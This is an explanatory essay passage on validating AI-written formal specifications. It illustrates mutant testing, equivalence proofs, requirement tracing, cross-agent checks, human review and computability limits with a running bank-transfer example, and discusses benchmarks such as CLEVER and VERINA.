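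If nobody had thought of charging Cy, the specification would have looked complete after the first correction. Tools can generate mutants automatically, but they typically make small changes to existing code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and are unlikely to add a fee for a third person. Some mutants are harmless. One that credits Bob before debiting Ann gives the same result, so a person may have to decide whether a mutant that passes is a fault.

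### Comparing it with a reference

If a trusted specification already exists, a prover can try to show that the new one is equivalent to it. This is the strongest automatic check if the trusted specification is right, because the proof covers every input.

Measuring how similar two specifications look is a poor substitute for proving them equivalent. In one of Nair and colleagues' examples, the model's specification and the reference both define the integer square root of *N* as the number *r* with *r*² ≤ *N* < (*r* + 1)². Lean accepted a proof that they are equivalent, but a measure of structural similarity scored them only 0.435 out of 1. Elsewhere the same measure gave a perfect score after the software cut both specifications down to fragments mentioning little more than a list of integers.

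Two specifications may be equivalent even if the search for a proof fails, since success depends heavily on the prover. On CLEVER's 161 tasks, Nair and colleagues' automatic search found no equivalence proofs in any of the four setups, but the agents that Sosso and colleagues tested did much better.

The other weakness is the reference itself. CLEVER's reference for the area of a triangle with base *a* and height *h* was meant to treat a base of zero separately. With brackets added to show how Lean groups it, the condition is:

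```
a = 0 → (result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 · result / a = h))
```

The first arrow covers everything after it, so the condition requires nothing when the base isn't zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it accepts 999 as well as 3.

Nair and colleagues point out that mistake but seem to have missed another. The reference for adding two integers, where *f* is the program, is:

```
∃ result, (f(x, y) = result → result − x − y = 0)
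```

They read this as equivalent to the model's specification, *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y*, and treat the failed search for a proof of equivalence as inconclusive. But as printed, the reference specification is true of every program. It only requires that some number `result` make the statement in brackets true, and any number other than *f*(*x*, *y*) does so by making the left side of the arrow false. The two specifications aren't equivalent, so the search could not have found a proof.

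### Proving what should follow

A transfer should leave the total amount of money in the bank unchanged. No clause of the specification states this, but it ought to follow. If the specification has the credit clause, the debit clause and the clause that protects other accounts, the new total is

(bal(s) − n) + (bal(r) + n) + (all other balances),

and the two *n*'s cancel. With only the original credit clause, the proof gets stuck because nothing is known about `bal'(s)` or the other accounts. The stuck goal therefore reveals both missing clauses, including the one that the mutants would have missed without the fee.

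A contradictory specification also passes this check. If Ann has 100 and sends 30 to herself, `s` and `r` are the same account, so the credit clause requires a balance of 130 and the debit clause requires 70. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a prover can prove that the total stays the same and also that it doubles. Checking the specification against one example in which Ann's balance correctly stays at 100 would expose the error.

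It helps to prove that a specification's assumptions can be met. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which a model that translates mathematics into Lean received the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable. Looking for one possible value of *x* would have revealed the problem.

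### Tracing each clause to a requirement

A test can show that a specification is wrong without showing which part to change. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, address this with a system called VeriSpecGen. It works as follows:

1. A model splits the request into small requirements, each about one behaviour.
2. It writes tests for each requirement, with right outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs, and records which requirement each test belongs to.
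3. It writes a Lean specification, with separate clauses for separate requirements where possible.
4. Lean tries to prove or disprove that the specification gives the right verdict on each test. If Lean can't decide, a model judges that test.
5. When a test fails, the model receives the requirement behind it and repairs the clauses concerned.
6. Once all the tests pass, a model tries to invent new ones that break the specification.

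One request was for the most frequent element of a list, with a rule for ties. In the list [1,2], both elements occur once, so the answer depends on that rule. The first specification accepted the wrong element. Because the failed test belonged to the requirement about ties, the model had to change only that part of the specification.

VeriSpecGen scored 86.6% on VERINA's specification task with Claude Opus 4.5. Across several models, it improved on the benchmark's own method by up to 31.8 points. When Ye and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that splitting the request into requirements mattered most. They also trained two smaller models on records of the repairs, which raised the models' scores by 15.6 and 18.2 points.

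This is good evidence that precise feedback helps a model write better specifications. But if the model leaves out a requirement in step 1, no later step is designed to restore it. For the bank transfer, a list that included only the credit would produce a weak specification, even though every clause would be correctly traced to its source. The tests also take their correct outputs from a reference program. If no such program exists, a model writes one, and any misreading in it carries over into the tests.

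### Asking another agent

A second agent can write its own specification from the same request. If a prover or a random search finds an output that one specification accepts and the other rejects, at least one specification is wrong or the request is ambiguous. For the bank transfer, a specification with a debit clause would reject the result in which Ann keeps her 100, while one without the clause would accept it.

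This check can't catch a misreading that both agents share, which is likely if they run on the same model. It can also raise many false alarms, because requests like those in CLEVER often have several reasonable readings.

Clover, the early system for Dafny, regenerates parts of a program from one another. Paltenghi and Chandra use a related test in AfterVibe, where the specifications are in English. A new agent gets only the specification and the project as it was before the change, and must write the code again. The system then compares the new code with the original, using tests, a list of expected behaviours and a model's overall judgement, and gives a score out of 6.

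One example is a tool that deletes a customer's leftover records. The recovered specification distinguished between failing to read a record and failing to delete it, and the rebuilt tool scored 6. The developer's summary of the change didn't mention this distinction, and an agent that worked from the summary treated the two failures alike. Its code also didn't compile, and it scored 0.5. Across 72 projects at Meta, the recovered specifications averaged 5.06, and 5.74 after the system revised the weak ones.

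Rebuilding a program from its specification is a good test of whether the specification is useful to a competent programmer, but a much weaker test of whether a proof against it would show that the program does what was meant. An agent asked to write a bank transfer will almost certainly debit the sender even if the specification doesn't require it, so the rebuilt program would work and the gap would go unnoticed. A mutant that skips the debit exposes the gap because it still satisfies the specification.

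### Having a person read it

All the other checks leave some decisions to a person, such as which outputs are wrong or which reference to trust. A reader can also notice a problem that nobody had listed. But careful people still miss many errors. About half of CLEVER's references were wrong, even though the exercises were short.

Length makes a specification harder to check. The AlphaProof Code theorems about `libsignal` leave 26,000 lines for readers to trust. AfterVibe's English specifications are on average 5.6 times shorter than the code changes they describe, and Paltenghi and Chandra hope people will review the specifications instead of the code. However, someone still has to connect an English specification to the formal one that the prover uses.

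Behaviour is probably easier to review than formulas. Few people would spot a missing debit clause in a long file, but almost anyone would object to a specification that lets Ann send 30 and still have 100. Examples and mutants can reveal such cases, so the reader only has to judge them.

### Whether specification is now the hard part

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, argue that AI has made proofs so much easier to produce that the bottleneck is now writing specifications and accurate models of the code. Their firm benefits if customers believe this, but they also cite outside evidence, including a benchmark in which AI models describe existing systems in TLA+. When Claude was asked to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook version of the method, Raft. The description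 passed every check in place at the time but had little to do with Etcd's code. The leading models' descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real system.

One recommendation is to translate code mechanically, with a verified or tested translator, instead of asking a model to interpret it. Fixing a mistake in a translation rule then corrects it everywhere the rule is used. This helps with the model of the code, but it can't determine what the code is meant to do. For a queue shared by several programs, someone still has to decide whether the property that matters is memory safety, the order of the items or something else.

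The results in the previous section mostly support Tolmach and Klaus, though proof and specification aren't entirely separate problems. As the diamond problem showed, a weak prover favours specifications that copy the code. Stronger provers should therefore make good specifications easier to use, even if they don't help identify them.

Keles is more concerned with people who must judge claims of verification. A bug report is easy to check, but a claim that software is formally verified depends on definitions and models that an outsider will struggle to assess. Readers used to rely on the researchers' reputations and years of review, but Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than reviewers can examine. He wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling whole programs "formally verified", and to keep testing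 alongside proof.

Naming the properties would have prevented several of the misunderstandings in earlier sections, and it takes almost no effort. The contrast with bug reports is not clear-cut, though. A crash is easy to confirm, but confirming a logic bug requires knowing what the program should do, and specifications have the same problem. Keles (2026) describes a version of this problem in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*. He filed more than 500 bug reports in a month and wondered whether the bugs mattered, since billions of users had apparently never encountered them.

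Shuvendu Lahiri treats translating intent into a formal specification as a measurable research problem. In his 2024 paper on formalizing user intent in languages such as Dafny, he tested whether specifications reject faulty programs, without using a reference specification or a model as judge. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, doubts that technology can do much about this problem. He argues that for most software, whether a specification suits its purpose depends on the outside world, so a programming language can't settle it.

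Each view seems right about a different kind of mistake. A model that drops the debit clause has made a technical error, which the checks in this section can catch. Whether the bank should let a customer overdraw an account is a business decision, and someone at the bank has to make it before any test can check the specification against it.

### What an impossibility result rules out

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in October 2026 that faithful translation from ordinary language into formal statements can't be computed in general. Such a result would mean that no program can translate every possible request correctly, but a program could still translate most requests correctly, or return no translation for difficult ones. Turing and Church's result about proofs had a similar form, and provers have become very useful despite it.

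Comparing two formal specifications has a limit of the same kind, which is easier to demonstrate. Take any program *M* and consider these specifications for a function of a whole number *x*:

```
A:  the result is 0
B:  the result is 1 if M stops within x steps, and 0 otherwise
```

One can check either for any particular *x* by running *M* for *x* steps. But they are equivalent only if *M* never stops, and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide this for every program. So no tool can always tell whether a specification matches its reference, even when both are written in a formal language.

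Partial checks avoid this limit because they don't have to give an answer in every case. If an example shows that a specification accepts a wrong output, the specification is wrong, regardless of what is computable in general. But a specification that passes all the examples may still be wrong.

Short specifications are valuable mainly because people can read them. They don't avoid the limit in any useful way. There are only finitely many requests of under 1,000 characters, so if each had one correct translation, a table of them all would be a correct program. Computability alone therefore can't rule out such a program. But nobody could write that table, and even a short statement can be extremely hard to assess. Two of CLEVER's short exercises turned out to depend on famous open conjectures.

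Questions to the user help with a different obstacle, ambiguity in the request. Two people can type "remove duplicates" and mean different things, so no program that sees only those words can satisfy both. The user's answers supply the missing information. To choose among *k* possible readings, a program needs at least log₂ *k* yes-or-no questions in the worst case. Claude found just under three readings per CLEVER problem on average, and two well-chosen questions can separate up to four.

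The questions can only separate readings that are on the list, and the user has to know the answer. Anyone at the bank can easily answer "Ann has 100 and sends Bob 30. May she still have 100?" Someone also has to think to ask what happens when Ann sends money to herself.
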